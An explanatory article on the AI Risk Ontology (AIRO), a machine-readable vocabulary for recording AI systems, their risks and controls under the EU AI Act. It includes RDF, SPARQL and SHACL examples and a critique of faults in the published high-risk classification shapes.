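# The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO): a machine-readable model of AI risks for the EU AI Act

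## What AIRO is for, and the law and standards it draws on

The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) is a formal vocabulary for describing an AI system, the people involved with it, and the risks of its use. In computing, an ontology lists the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them, in a form that software can process. Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan J. Pandit and Dave Lewis, of the ADAPT Centre at Trinity College Dublin, presented AIRO in a paper titled *AIRO* at the SEMANTiCS conference in Vienna in September 2022. They designed it for the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal, and took their core risk terms from International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. Anyone may reuse AIRO under an open licence.

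AIRO addresses a record-keeping problem. Suppose an invented program, CVSorter, ranks job applicants. Its maker knows what data went into it, the employer that buys it knows who acts on the rankings, and a public authority may one day need both to judge whether the program is lawful. If all this is kept in ordinary documents, the description of a risk becomes outdated when the maker retrains the model. Firms may also use different words, such as "hazard" and "threat", for the same thing, and an inspector who wants to find every hiring tool with no safeguard against discrimination has to read every file. Golpayegani and colleagues say such records are hard to maintain and audit because AI changes quickly and many parties each hold part of the information. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and the 2022 paper contains no test of whether auditors work faster or make fewer mistakes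 with an ontology than with plain text.

AIRO stores the results of risk management but does not perform it. Methods for testing a model for bias or measuring its robustness are outside its scope, as Golpayegani (2025) explains in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In its overview of the law, the European Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or sorts CVs, and companies must meet a list of duties before putting these on the market. The third covers systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The lowest level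 covers everything else, such as spam filters, and the Act adds no new rules for it. The Commission places the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU at this level. AIRO focuses mainly on high-risk systems.

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is based on product safety law and, according to the European Commission's service desk, has two conditions that must both hold. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and that product must need a third-party conformity assessment. The second is based on Annex III, which lists uses in sensitive areas such as education, employment and policing. A system with a listed use is high-risk unless an exception in Article 6(3) applies. CVSorter would fall under Annex III, the route AIRO's makers set out to model. After a postponement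 in July 2026, the duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

Most of those duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. Golpayegani also reads the Act as leaving the provider to determine whether a system is high-risk.

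Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system, and to review and update it regularly. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed the draft of this article and described it as a kind of backup to the Act's separate requirements on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and so on. The drafters assumed that some risk would remain even in a system that met all of these requirements, so Article 9 requires the provider to find that risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. Because the risks depend on the system and change over time, a record-keeper cannot rely on a fixed form that lists them in advance.

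Article 11 requires technical documentation, which Annex IV says must include the system's intended purpose, its developers and version, the hardware it runs on, its data and test reports, the human oversight measures, the risks with their sources and controls, and the standards applied. Assessors judge conformity with the Act largely from this documentation. Providers of Annex III systems must also register certain information in an EU database, and Golpayegani points out that the Act requires a machine-readable format for this. The Act does not require one for the technical documentation, so the reason to use an ontology there is convenience.

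The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under *Article 40*, a high-risk system that follows such a standard is presumed to conform to the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts the system's conformity has to disprove it. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, by April 2025. The full set missed that deadline and had still not appeared when Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues wrote *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026).

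### The ISO standards

There were no harmonised standards to model, so AIRO's makers used international standards that looked like strong candidates to become harmonised. Some researchers doubt that these standards suit the Act, because ISO's concept of risk centres on an organisation's own objectives. Four of the standards are relevant here.

| Standard | What it supplies | Version cited in the 2022 paper | Use in AIRO |
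|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | A general process for managing an organisation's risks: identify, analyse, evaluate, treat | Published 2018 | Core risk concepts and relations |
| ISO 31073 | Definitions of general risk terms, such as risk source, consequence and likelihood | Published 2022 | Definitions of the risk concepts |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Definitions of AI terms and of the roles people play around an AI system | Final draft | More detailed AI concepts |
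| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI | Draft | A later check that AIRO's terms still fit |

ISO/IEC 23894 came out in February 2023. Despite its subject, it led to no changes in AIRO because it takes its definitions from the other three, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper. Because the Act and the AI terminology standard sometimes define the same term differently, the researchers gave priority to the Act and used the standards only where the Act has no definition.

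### How an ontology records a risk

An ontology consists mainly of classes and properties. A class is a kind of thing, such as `AISystem` or `Risk`. A property is a named relation between things, such as `hasRisk`. To describe a particular system, a user writes statements in RDF (Resource Description Framework). RDF is the basic data model of a family of web standards called the Semantic Web. Each statement is a triple of a subject, a property and an object. Here are four triples about CVSorter, using names from the 2022 version of AIRO.

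```
ex:CVSorter             a                     airo:AISystem .
ex:CVSorter             airo:hasRisk          ex:UnfairRanking .
ex:BiasedHiringRecords  airo:isRiskSourceFor  ex:UnfairRanking .
ex:ManualReview         airo:modifiesEvent    ex:UnfairRanking .
```

The prefix `ex:` marks names made up for the example, and `airo:` marks names that AIRO defines. The bare `a` is shorthand for "is a member of the class". In English, the triples mean that CVSorter is an AI system and has a risk, the unfair ranking of applicants. Biased hiring records are a source of that risk, and manual review of the rankings is a control that acts on it. Three of the triples include `ex:UnfairRanking`, so they form a small graph that software can follow from the system to the risk and on to the control.

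Software can also infer facts that nobody typed in. None of the four lines puts `ex:BiasedHiringRecords` in a class. But the online documentation, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, gives `isRiskSourceFor` a domain of `RiskSource` and a range of `Risk`, so whatever comes before the property is a risk source and whatever comes after it is a risk. A reasoning program adds both facts using these declarations, which are written in OWL, the Web Ontology Language.

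SPARQL is the standard language for querying such graphs. A query is a pattern with blanks, and a question mark marks each blank. This one looks for risks of CVSorter that have no control on record:

```
SELECT ?risk WHERE {
  ex:CVSorter airo:hasRisk ?risk .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?control airo:modifiesEvent ?risk }
}
```

The query returns nothing when run on the four triples. Without the triple about manual review, it returns `ex:UnfairRanking`. If the inspector replaces `ex:CVSorter` with another blank, `?system`, the query will search the records of a thousand systems, provided that every provider has used AIRO's terms. The query checks only the records, so a company that has a control but forgot to enter it gets the same result as a company that has none.

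SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, lets a user write conditions, called shapes, that a graph must meet, and a validator lists the failures. Annex IV requires information about who developed the system, so a shape might require at least one `isDevelopedBy` triple for every member of `AISystem`. CVSorter's graph has none, so it would fail, and the validator would return whatever message the shape's writer had attached, such as the number of the clause in Annex IV. Golpayegani's thesis includes a similar shape that requires every system to have a provider. Such a shape detects a missing name but doesn't check whether a given name is correct.

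### What an ontology adds to a taxonomy

Lists of AI risks were common before AIRO. A 2022 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorted sources of risk into three categories and harms into those affecting people, organisations and systems. A taxonomy by Andrade and Kontschieder went further, giving root causes, effects, the values at stake and measures to mitigate the harm. Golpayegani and colleagues found that such work lacked a formal model of how the entries relate, such as how a risk relates to its controls. A taxonomy can list "biased hiring records" under data problems and "manual review" under safeguards without giving software a way to link the two. AIRO links such entries through the relations `isRiskSourceFor` and `modifiesEvent`.

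The lists have since grown much longer. A spreadsheet from MIT FutureTech holds 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. In their 2026 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues do not call it machine-readable. This is a strict use of the term, because any program can open the file, but a spreadsheet doesn't formally define what its columns mean or how they relate. The same paper notes that the Artificial Intelligence Ontology, despite its name, has 444 concepts and no properties to relate them.

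AIRO supplies the relation between a risk and its remedy, but a person has to decide whether, for example, manual review is a good remedy for unfair ranking, and enter that judgement. Its developers therefore saw the existing taxonomies as material for filling AIRO and did not present it as a replacement for them. Risk ontologies already existed for software projects and for the disclosure of personal information online, but the developers knew of none that was specific to AI or that expressed the basic concepts of the ISO 31000 series.

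### The 2022 paper's questions and method

In 2022, Golpayegani and colleagues asked what information is needed to determine whether an AI system is high-risk under the Act, and what information about a high-risk system's risks and impacts must be maintained according to the Act and the ISO standards. They addressed both questions by analysing the legal text and the standards. They also asked how far Semantic Web technologies can help to represent that information and generate the documentation, which they addressed by building AIRO and trying it out.

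To build AIRO, they combined a well-known beginner's guide, *Ontology Development 101*, with Linked Open Terms, an iterative method that suited a law that was still changing. They began by setting requirements, some of them written as competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. For example, "What domain is the system intended to be used in?" calls for a class `Domain` and a property to connect a system to it. For the technical documentation, they went through Annex IV clause by clause and noted the classes and properties that each item needs. The clause on risk management, for instance, needs an `AISystem`, the property `hasRisk` and a `Risk`. They kept the clause numbers beside the entries so that, if the Act was later amended, they could tell which parts of AIRO to revisit.

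To implement AIRO, its developers took the core risk concepts from the ISO 31000 series and the top-level AI concepts from the Act, then added detail from the Act and the AI terminology standard. They worked partly from the bottom up, collecting specific purposes that the Act mentions, such as dispatching emergency services or assessing tests, and grouping them under six general ones, including monitoring and making decisions.

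AIRO's developers checked it against the competency questions and ran it through OOPS!, a program that scans ontologies for common design errors. They also used it to describe two real systems, an identity check for Uber drivers and a Spanish police tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Both came from AIAAIC, a public repository that then held more than 850 incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, and were chosen partly because detailed information was available. The check against competency questions is limited evidence because the developers wrote the questions from their own reading of the Act. Passing it shows that AIRO covers everything they thought necessary, but not that they read the law correctly. The two real systems are a more independent test, but they are a small sample, and poorly documented systems were unlikely to be chosen.

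The remaining steps were publication, with web documentation generated from the ontology file, and maintenance. The team expected to revise AIRO whenever a new version of the Act appeared, and as incident repositories revealed types of AI and impact that it did not yet cover.

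## How AIRO describes an AI system and its risks

AIRO's model has two parts, linked by the property `hasRisk`. One describes an AI system, its use and the people around it, and the other describes what could go wrong and the measures taken to address it. Some names in version 1.0 of the ontology file (Golpayegani, 2023) differ from the 2022 names in the CVSorter triples. For instance, the property linking a control to a risk was `modifiesEvent` and is now `modifiesRiskConcept`.

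### The system and the people around it

AIRO describes a system mostly through six classes. For CVSorter, the invented program that ranks job applicants, a provider might fill them in like this.

| Class | What it holds | Property | Entry for CVSorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Purpose` | The end goal of the use | `hasPurpose` | Ranking job applicants |
| `Domain` | The area or sector | `isAppliedWithinDomain` | Employment |
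| `AICapability` | What the system can do towards its purpose | `hasCapability` | Extracting skills from CVs |
| `AITechnique` | The approach behind it | `usesTechnique` | Supervised machine learning |
| `AIComponent` | A part of the system | `hasComponent` | Ranking model, past hiring records |
| `LocalityOfUse` | The facility or institution where people use it | `isUsedWithinLocality` | The employer's offices |

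AIRO records a system's purpose separately from its capability, because the same capability can serve different purposes. Uber's identity check used facial recognition, a capability, for the purpose of making sure that only the registered driver used an account. Police could use the same capability to search a crowd. AIRO's `Purpose` is narrower than the Act's "intended purpose", which, as Golpayegani points out, includes the context and conditions of use. AIRO covers those in other classes.

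A component can have its own version, components and risks, so an inspector looking for all of a system's risks has to query its components too. If CVSorter's maker attaches a risk to the ranking model instead of the whole program, the pattern `ex:CVSorter airo:hasRisk ?risk` will miss it, but `ex:CVSorter airo:hasComponent*/airo:hasRisk ?risk` will find it, because the asterisk tells the software to follow zero or more `hasComponent` links.

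The online documentation, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, mistakenly gives `HardwarePlatform` as the range of `isUsedWithinLocality`. A reasoning program using that declaration would infer that the employer's offices are a hardware platform.

AIRO has five main roles for people and organisations. It takes its definitions of provider and deployer from the Act, and treats both as kinds of `AIOperator`. The developer, a term from the AI terminology standard, is whoever builds the system, and may not be the company that sells it. The AI user interacts with the system, and the AI subject is anyone the system is used on or affects. With CVSorter, the employer is the deployer, a recruiter who reads the rankings is a user, and the applicants are subjects.

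One person can have two roles, as Uber's drivers did when they submitted to a face check and could lose their work as a result. A subject may also be someone nobody meant to involve. In Golpayegani's thesis, the record for Proctify, an invented exam-monitoring program, lists both the student and anyone else in the room as subjects. AIRO can also record how much control a person has over the system's output, such as whether they can opt out of it, challenge it or have it reversed.

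### From risk source to impact

The second half of the model is a chain of four classes:

```
RiskSource --isRiskSourceFor--> Risk
Risk --hasConsequence--> Consequence
Consequence --hasImpact--> Impact
```

In 2022, Golpayegani and colleagues listed bias in the algorithm's training as the risk source for the Uber system. The risk was inaccuracy in identifying Black, Asian and minority ethnic drivers, and the consequence was that the system failed to recognise some of them. Uber ended a driver's contract after two failed checks in a row, so the impact was unfair dismissal.

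A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk, whether or not it involves anyone outside the organisation. An impact is the effect of that outcome on people, society or the environment. The property `hasImpactOnStakeholder` records who suffers the impact, and `hasImpactOnArea` records what it damages, such as physical health or the right to non-discrimination. In the file, `Impact` is a subclass of `Consequence`, so one impact can lead to another through `hasImpact`; for example, dismissal can lead to debt.

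In 2022, AIRO defined a risk source as an event. It now uses the definition from ISO 31073, an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. This fits sources such as a biased dataset, which is a lasting condition rather than an event. Hazards and threats are kinds of risk source, while misuse is a kind of risk.

A vulnerability is a property of a system or component that leaves it susceptible to a risk source. For example, a face recognition model trained on few dark-skinned faces might be susceptible to poor lighting. AIRO links the lighting to the model's weakness through the relation `exploitsVulnerability`.

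ISO 31073 defines a risk control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. AIRO extends this definition so that a control can also act on a risk's sources, consequences and impacts. A user can specify what the control does with `detectsRiskConcept`, `mitigatesRiskConcept` or `eliminatesRiskConcept`, all special cases of `modifiesRiskConcept`.

### Three definitions of risk

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 31073 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. AIRO defines it as a "state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm and is expressed through its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity.

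If an employer does not know how much money CVSorter will save, the chance of saving more than planned is a risk under the ISO definition but not under the other two, because it harms nobody. The chance that the program unfairly ranks women low is a risk under all three, but under ISO's definition only because it affects some objective, such as avoiding fines or hiring fairly.

Golpayegani wrote a new definition of risk partly because neither existing one is specific to AI. The new definition leaves out benefits because the Act doesn't weigh risks against benefits. Golpayegani also thought likelihood and severity alone were not enough for a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and says that naming the sources of a risk encourages providers to deal with it early.

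The Act defines risk as an amount, but AIRO defines it as a thing with a description and has no rule for calculating an amount from that description. AIRO allows a likelihood on any of the four links in the chain and a severity on consequences and impacts. Its definition of `hasLikelihood` doesn't specify whether a likelihood assumes that the previous link has already happened. Suppose a provider enters likelihoods of 0.2 for a risk, 0.5 for its consequence and 0.1 for the impact. If each figure assumes that the previous link has happened, the chance of the impact through this chain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. If each figure is the overall chance of that event, the chance of the impact is 0.1.

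AIRO also has no class for the result of combining likelihood with severity. Many organisations multiply the two scores or look them up in a grid, but they would have to do this outside AIRO and add their own term for the result. The Act doesn't give a formula either, so a fixed rule in AIRO would have gone beyond the law.

### VioGén and its two risks

Spain's interior ministry uses a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again by the same perpetrator. The estimate helps determine whether the victim gets police protection. A victim who files a report answers a questionnaire, and a statistical model turns the answers into a score. Ambiguous questions or bad timing can lead to a wrong score, so officers can raise it. Golpayegani and colleagues cite an external audit by the Eticas Foundation, which found that in most cases officers trusted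 the score despite warning signs. This over-reliance on a machine's output is called automation bias.

In the current vocabulary, their account comes out roughly as follows.

```
ex:VioGen              a                           airo:AISystem .
ex:VioGen              airo:hasPurpose             ex:AssessRiskOfNewAssault .
ex:VioGen              airo:isAppliedWithinDomain  ex:LawEnforcement .
ex:VioGen              airo:isDeployedBy           ex:InteriorMinistry .
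ex:VioGen              airo:hasAIUser              ex:PoliceOfficer .
ex:VioGen              airo:hasAISubject           ex:Victim .
```

ex:VioGen              airo:hasRisk                ex:WrongPrediction .
ex:PoorInputData       airo:isRiskSourceFor        ex:WrongPrediction .
ex:WrongPrediction     airo:hasConsequence         ex:VictimUnprotected .
ex:VictimUnprotected   airo:hasImpact              ex:VictimAssaulted .
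ex:VictimAssaulted     airo:hasSeverity            ex:Critical .
ex:VictimAssaulted     airo:hasImpactOnArea        ex:SafetyOfVictim .
ex:RaisingTheScore     airo:mitigatesRiskConcept   ex:WrongPrediction .

ex:VioGen              airo:hasRisk                ex:OverReliance .
ex:OverReliance        airo:hasConsequence         ex:ScoreNotRaised .
ex:ScoreNotRaised      airo:hasImpact              ex:VictimAssaulted .
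```

The 2022 paper listed the ministry as the AI user. Under the current definitions, the ministry is the deployer and the officers are the users, which suits this case better because the officers are the ones who over-rely on the system.

In this graph the two risks meet only at the assault. No triple shows that over-reliance undoes the safeguard against wrong predictions. An inspector who searches for risks without a control will get `ex:OverReliance` and nothing else, and may conclude that the ministry has wrong predictions in hand. One more triple helps:

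```
ex:RaisingTheScore     airo:hasRisk                ex:OverReliance .
```

The control now carries a risk of its own. AIRO allows this because `hasRisk` has no domain. If its domain were `AISystem`, a reasoning program would conclude that raising the score is an AI system. OOPS!, the program that scans ontologies for design errors, flagged properties with missing domains or ranges, and Golpayegani and colleagues explain that they left them open on purpose, for flexibility. An inspector can then look for controls that have a weakness:

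```
SELECT ?risk ?control ?weakness WHERE {
  ?control airo:mitigatesRiskConcept ?risk .
  ?control airo:hasRisk ?weakness .
}
```

This query returns one row with the wrong prediction, the raising of the score and the over-reliance. The row doesn't show whether the risk defeats the control or is only a side effect of it. For example, if officers raised scores too freely, the police might run short of staff for the most urgent cases. That would be a side effect, but its triple would have the same form. A user could add a property such as `ex:defeatsControl`, but software written for AIRO would not recognise it.

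Some risk will remain even when officers correct the score. Article 9 requires this residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. AIRO has no class for residual risk, but the ontology file has a property, `hasResidualRisk`, that links one risk to another. The online documentation omits this property. A provider could use it to link `ex:WrongPrediction` to a new risk, `ex:UncorrectedPrediction`, and give the new risk its own likelihood and consequences.

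AIRO has no term for whether the residual risk is acceptable, or for the criteria used to judge this. Golpayegani's thesis lists such criteria among the information that ISO/IEC 23894 calls for, but the thesis's competency questions cover only what the residual risk is. AIRO's property for residual risk also applies only to individual risks, so it can't describe the residual risk of the whole system.

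### Filling in Annex IV by query

Because AIRO has classes and properties for many of the items in Annex IV, a query can fetch the content for those rows of the technical documentation. This query collects most of what the risk section needs:

```
SELECT ?risk ?source ?consequence ?impact ?control WHERE {
  ex:VioGen airo:hasRisk ?risk .
  OPTIONAL { ?source airo:isRiskSourceFor ?risk }
  OPTIONAL { ?risk airo:hasConsequence ?consequence .
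             ?consequence airo:hasImpact ?impact }
  OPTIONAL { ?control airo:mitigatesRiskConcept ?risk }
}
```

`OPTIONAL` keeps a risk in the results when part of its record is missing. The results match Golpayegani and colleagues' entries for VioGén, where "N/A" marks missing information.

| Item | Inaccurate predictions | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Poor quality of input data | N/A |
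| Consequence | Victim at risk remains unprotected | Officers do not change the score when necessary |
| Impact | Assault on the victim | Assault on the victim |
| Control | Manual change of the score | N/A |

The gap in the bottom row matters most because the risk that disables the only safeguard has no recorded safeguard of its own. However, "N/A" means only that the researchers' public sources had no information. The police may have trained officers to question the score without any source mentioning it. When a provider fills in the graph from its own files, such a gap is still a useful reminder that a safeguard may be missing.

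The paper's table leaves out rows that were empty for both VioGén and Uber. It has no row for likelihood, test data or hardware, although the researchers read Annex IV as requiring all three. Expected accuracy is listed only as "high" for both systems, with no figure, even though both came from a repository of incidents and inaccuracy was a risk in each.

Queries can also check for a safeguard. One in Golpayegani's thesis returns true or false depending on whether any logging measure addresses harm to the right to non-discrimination. It covers only measures attached to the risk, the consequence or the impact, so it would miss one attached to the risk source. Another script follows `hasDocumentation` from a model to its page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and fetches the model's licence.

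The 2022 paper presented AIRO as a way to generate the technical documentation. By 2025, Golpayegani had concluded that AIRO and its companion vocabulary, VAIR, are insufficient for this because they cover only part of what Annex IV requires and do not model activities and processes. Golpayegani gives the example of monitoring a system after its release, for which a provider has to document both the plan and what people did. For VioGén, AIRO can record that officers may raise the score, but it has no class for the occasions when they did.

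The thesis sorts the documentation for Article 9 into four groups: the context of the system and the organisation, the set-up of the risk management system, the processes before, during and after operation, and the results. AIRO mainly covers the results and some of the context. In 2022 the team planned to borrow terms from PROV, an ontology for recording who did what and when, but AIRO does not reuse it. For other items, such as the system's architecture, AIRO only stores a link to a document, which has to be written separately.

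### Risks to organisations and risks to people

AIRO takes most of its risk terms from ISO. In 2023, Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, questioned whether ISO's approach fits the Act. According to Golpayegani, they objected that the ISO/IEC standards deal mainly with risks to organisations, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. They found ISO/IEC 23894 valuable as guidance but insufficient for Article 9. A company could follow such a standard carefully and still give little weight to a harm to individuals that poses no risk to the company.

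Golpayegani accepts that the fit is poor, but argues that harm to people also becomes a risk to the organisation, through penalties and loss of reputation. That holds only when someone discovers the harm and traces it to the system. If a woman is assaulted after VioGén gave her a low risk score, the police may never learn that the score was at fault.

In their 2026 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues reply that AIRO's split between consequence and impact deals with the objection, because `Impact` directs attention to people and society. The split was already in the 2022 version, so they did not introduce it in response. It does help, because it gives a provider who uses AIRO a specific place to record the assault, the person who suffers it and the right or interest at stake.

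But AIRO does not require a risk record to include an impact. A record that stops at "complaints to the company rise" is valid, although a SHACL shape could require at least one impact for every risk. The definitions also keep some of ISO's focus on objectives. AIRO defines a consequence as an outcome "affecting objectives", and because `Impact` is a subclass of `Consequence`, every impact formally meets that definition too.

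Consequences and impacts are also hard to tell apart in practice. For VioGén, the 2022 paper lists "victim at risk remains unprotected" as a consequence, though it concerns a person, and lower scores for women without children as an impact, though a score is a direct output of the system. Both choices are defensible, since a consequence may involve people and a biased score may itself be unfair treatment. But another modeller could easily have swapped them, and a search for all impacts on people would then return different results for the same facts.

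The split therefore resolves the objection only for the vocabulary. The standards also guide organisations in deciding which risks deserve attention and how much risk is tolerable. AIRO leaves those decisions to its users, so a provider could consider only the company's interests when making them and still produce a valid AIRO record of the outcome.

A European standard on risk management could settle what providers must do. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for writing it. Golpayegani has been a member since the committee began in 2021. The standard had not appeared when Golpayegani and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, so the Act's definition of risk was still the only official European one to compare with AIRO's. If the committee keeps to the Act's definition, providers will probably need to record a combined level of risk, for which AIRO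 1.0 has no property.

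## How AIRO is used to test whether a system is high-risk

A provider has to know whether its system is high-risk before it can tell which duties apply. According to Golpayegani, a company that wrongly treats a high-risk system as exempt can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and may have to withdraw the system from the EU market. AIRO's makers therefore rewrote the clauses of Annex III as conditions that software can check against a system's description.

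### Annex III in five concepts

In 2022, Golpayegani and colleagues identified seven concepts that together determine whether Annex III covers a system: its technique, domain, purpose, application, user, subject and environment of use. *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2023) cut the list to five: domain, purpose, capability, user and subject. The ADAPT Centre (2023) announced the paper as a way to make high-risk uses simpler to identify.

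Capability replaced application, and technique was dropped. The user was later renamed the deployer, the final Act's term for the same role. Some of the information about the environment of use moved into the purpose. In 2022, for example, the researchers recorded a criminal investigation as the environment in which police evaluate evidence. The later scheme combines the two in a single purpose, evaluating the reliability of evidence in the investigation of criminal offences.

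The final Annex III describes 25 categories of use in eight areas. For each category, Golpayegani marked the features that seemed, on an intuitive reading of the text, to make the use high-risk, then merged similar features into the smallest workable set. Golpayegani did this for five versions of the Act, from the April 2021 proposal to the final text of July 2024. The listed uses changed considerably, but the five concepts were enough to tell the categories apart in every version.

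That result does not show that the scheme can tell whether a system is high-risk. A scheme can distinguish police profiling from exam monitoring, both of which Annex III lists, and still fail to separate police profiling from police systems that Annex III does not cover.

Each category becomes a combination of values, many of which are "any". For instance, 18 of the 25 categories accept any capability. CVSorter would come under clause 4(a), which requires the domain of employment, a purpose such as evaluating job candidates, and a natural person as the subject. The clause accepts any capability and any deployer.

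In an outside study, *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) at Nokia Bell Labs developed a template for impact assessment reports that uses the five concepts to describe how a system is used. They revised the template over half-hour sessions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. Then they filled it in for an app that assists people in meetings, and asked 8 practitioners from the same company and 5 compliance experts to compare the result with a more typically structured report. The participants found the new report more complete and its coverage of impacts broader.

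Golpayegani counts this study as validation of the five concepts, and the study suggests that practitioners can work with them. But the participants compared whole reports, so their ratings do not measure the five concepts alone. Rating a report is also a different task from classifying a system under Annex III.

### Clause 6(e) as a combination

Clause 6(e) covers systems that law enforcement authorities, or EU bodies supporting them, use to profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. Golpayegani breaks the clause down as follows.

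| Concept | Value that clause 6(e) requires |
|---|---|
| Domain | Law enforcement |
| Purpose | Detecting, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences |
| Capability | Profiling |
| Deployer | A law enforcement authority or its agent, or an EU institution, body, office or agency |
| Subject | A natural person |

A system has to match all five rows. The table treats profiling as a capability and the criminal investigation as the purpose, whereas in the legal text profiling is the purpose and the investigation is the setting. A police force that follows the Act's wording and enters "profiling suspects" as its purpose will therefore not match the second row.

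### From description to report

The test starts with a description of the system, such as this one for an invented police program, SuspectFinder. The description takes its properties from AIRO and its values from VAIR, the companion vocabulary of more specific terms. A semicolon means that the next line has the same subject.

```
ex:SuspectFinder      a                           airo:AISystem ;
                      airo:isAppliedWithinDomain  ex:Policing ;
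                      airo:hasPurpose             ex:SolvingBurglaries ;
                      airo:hasCapability          ex:OffenderProfiling ;
                      airo:isDeployedBy           ex:CityPolice ;
                      airo:hasAISubject           ex:Suspect .

ex:Policing           a  vair:LawEnforcement .
ex:SolvingBurglaries  a  vair:InvestigatingCriminalOffences .
ex:OffenderProfiling  a  vair:Profiling .
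ex:CityPolice         a  vair:LawEnforcementAuthority .
ex:Suspect            a  vair:NaturalPerson .
```

A SPARQL query can then collect the five values in one row:

```
SELECT ?domain ?purpose ?capability ?deployer ?subject WHERE {
  ex:SuspectFinder airo:isAppliedWithinDomain ?domain ;
                   airo:hasPurpose    ?purpose ;
                   airo:hasCapability ?capability ;
                   airo:isDeployedBy  ?deployer ;
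                   airo:hasAISubject  ?subject .
}
```

This query only gathers information. In 2022, the researchers compared the results with Annex III by hand, and they also wrote SHACL shapes for two of its conditions to show how software could make the comparison. Golpayegani later wrote shapes for all of Annex III. W3C's *SHACL Core* (2026), from the consortium that sets web standards, calls the graph of conditions the shapes graph and the graph under test the data graph. The shape that Golpayegani's thesis prints for clause 6(e) looks like this when shortened to one kind of deployer:

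```
ex:Clause6e a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass airo:AISystem ;
  sh:message "High-risk under Annex III, 6(e)" ;
  sh:not [ sh:and (
    [ sh:path airo:isAppliedWithinDomain ; sh:class vair:LawEnforcement ]
    [ sh:path airo:hasPurpose ; sh:or (
        [ sh:class vair:DetectingCriminalOffences ]
        [ sh:class vair:InvestigatingCriminalOffences ]
        [ sh:class vair:ProsecutingCriminalOffences ] ) ]
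    [ sh:path airo:hasCapability ; sh:class vair:Profiling ]
    [ sh:path airo:isDeployedBy ; sh:class vair:LawEnforcementAuthority ]
    [ sh:path airo:hasAISubject ; sh:class vair:NaturalPerson ]
  ) ] .
```

`sh:targetClass` makes the validator examine every AI system in the data graph. `sh:and` holds if all five conditions hold, and `sh:not` reverses the result.

The shape puts `sh:not` before the five conditions because a SHACL validator reports failures. SuspectFinder meets all five conditions, so it fails the shape, and the validator produces a report with the message naming the clause. Without `sh:not`, SuspectFinder would pass and the validator would not report it. A system that conforms to the shape is not high-risk under 6(e), but it may be high-risk under another clause.

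Golpayegani preferred SHACL to other rule languages because it is an official web standard, always gives a yes or no, and can attach the legal source to the result. While writing each shape, Golpayegani tested it on two invented systems, one that met the clause and one that did not.

### Faults in the printed code

Two such tests per shape can easily miss errors that appear only in incomplete or more complicated descriptions. The printed code has several.

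The query returns a row only if all five values are present. If CVSorter's provider leaves out the capability, the query returns nothing, although any capability satisfies clause 4(a). The 2022 query required seven values, so it was even more likely to return nothing. Putting each line in an `OPTIONAL` block would solve this. The 2022 query also used `isUsedWithinDomain` for the domain, while the table of concepts in the same paper gives the property as `isAppliedWithinDomain`, so anyone who followed the table when describing a system would get no results. The thesis uses `isAppliedWithinDomain` throughout.

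The 6(e) shape has a more serious problem, caused by how SHACL defines `sh:class`. This constraint requires every value of a property to belong to a specified class, so it also holds when the property has no values.

If a provider enters only a single triple saying that `ex:CVSorter` is an AI system, with no domain, purpose, capability, deployer or subject, all five conditions hold and the validator reports CVSorter as a high-risk police profiling system. Golpayegani notes that SHACL can ensure that required information is present, but the printed shape doesn't include such a check. One of the 2022 shapes avoided part of the problem by testing the domain with `sh:hasValue`, which requires a matching value.

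The opposite error is worse for the public. Suppose SuspectFinder also schedules patrols, and the police force lists this as a second purpose. Scheduling patrols isn't detecting, investigating or prosecuting a crime, so the purpose condition no longer holds for every value. The shape then passes SuspectFinder, even though the program still profiles suspects.

The exam-monitoring program Proctify is a realistic example. In their 2026 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as potentially high-risk under clause 3(d), which covers monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. They list three purposes for it: detecting prohibited behaviour during a test, analysing facial behaviour and analysing video. Only the first matches the clause, so a shape for 3(d) on the same pattern as the one for 6(e) would miss Proctify.

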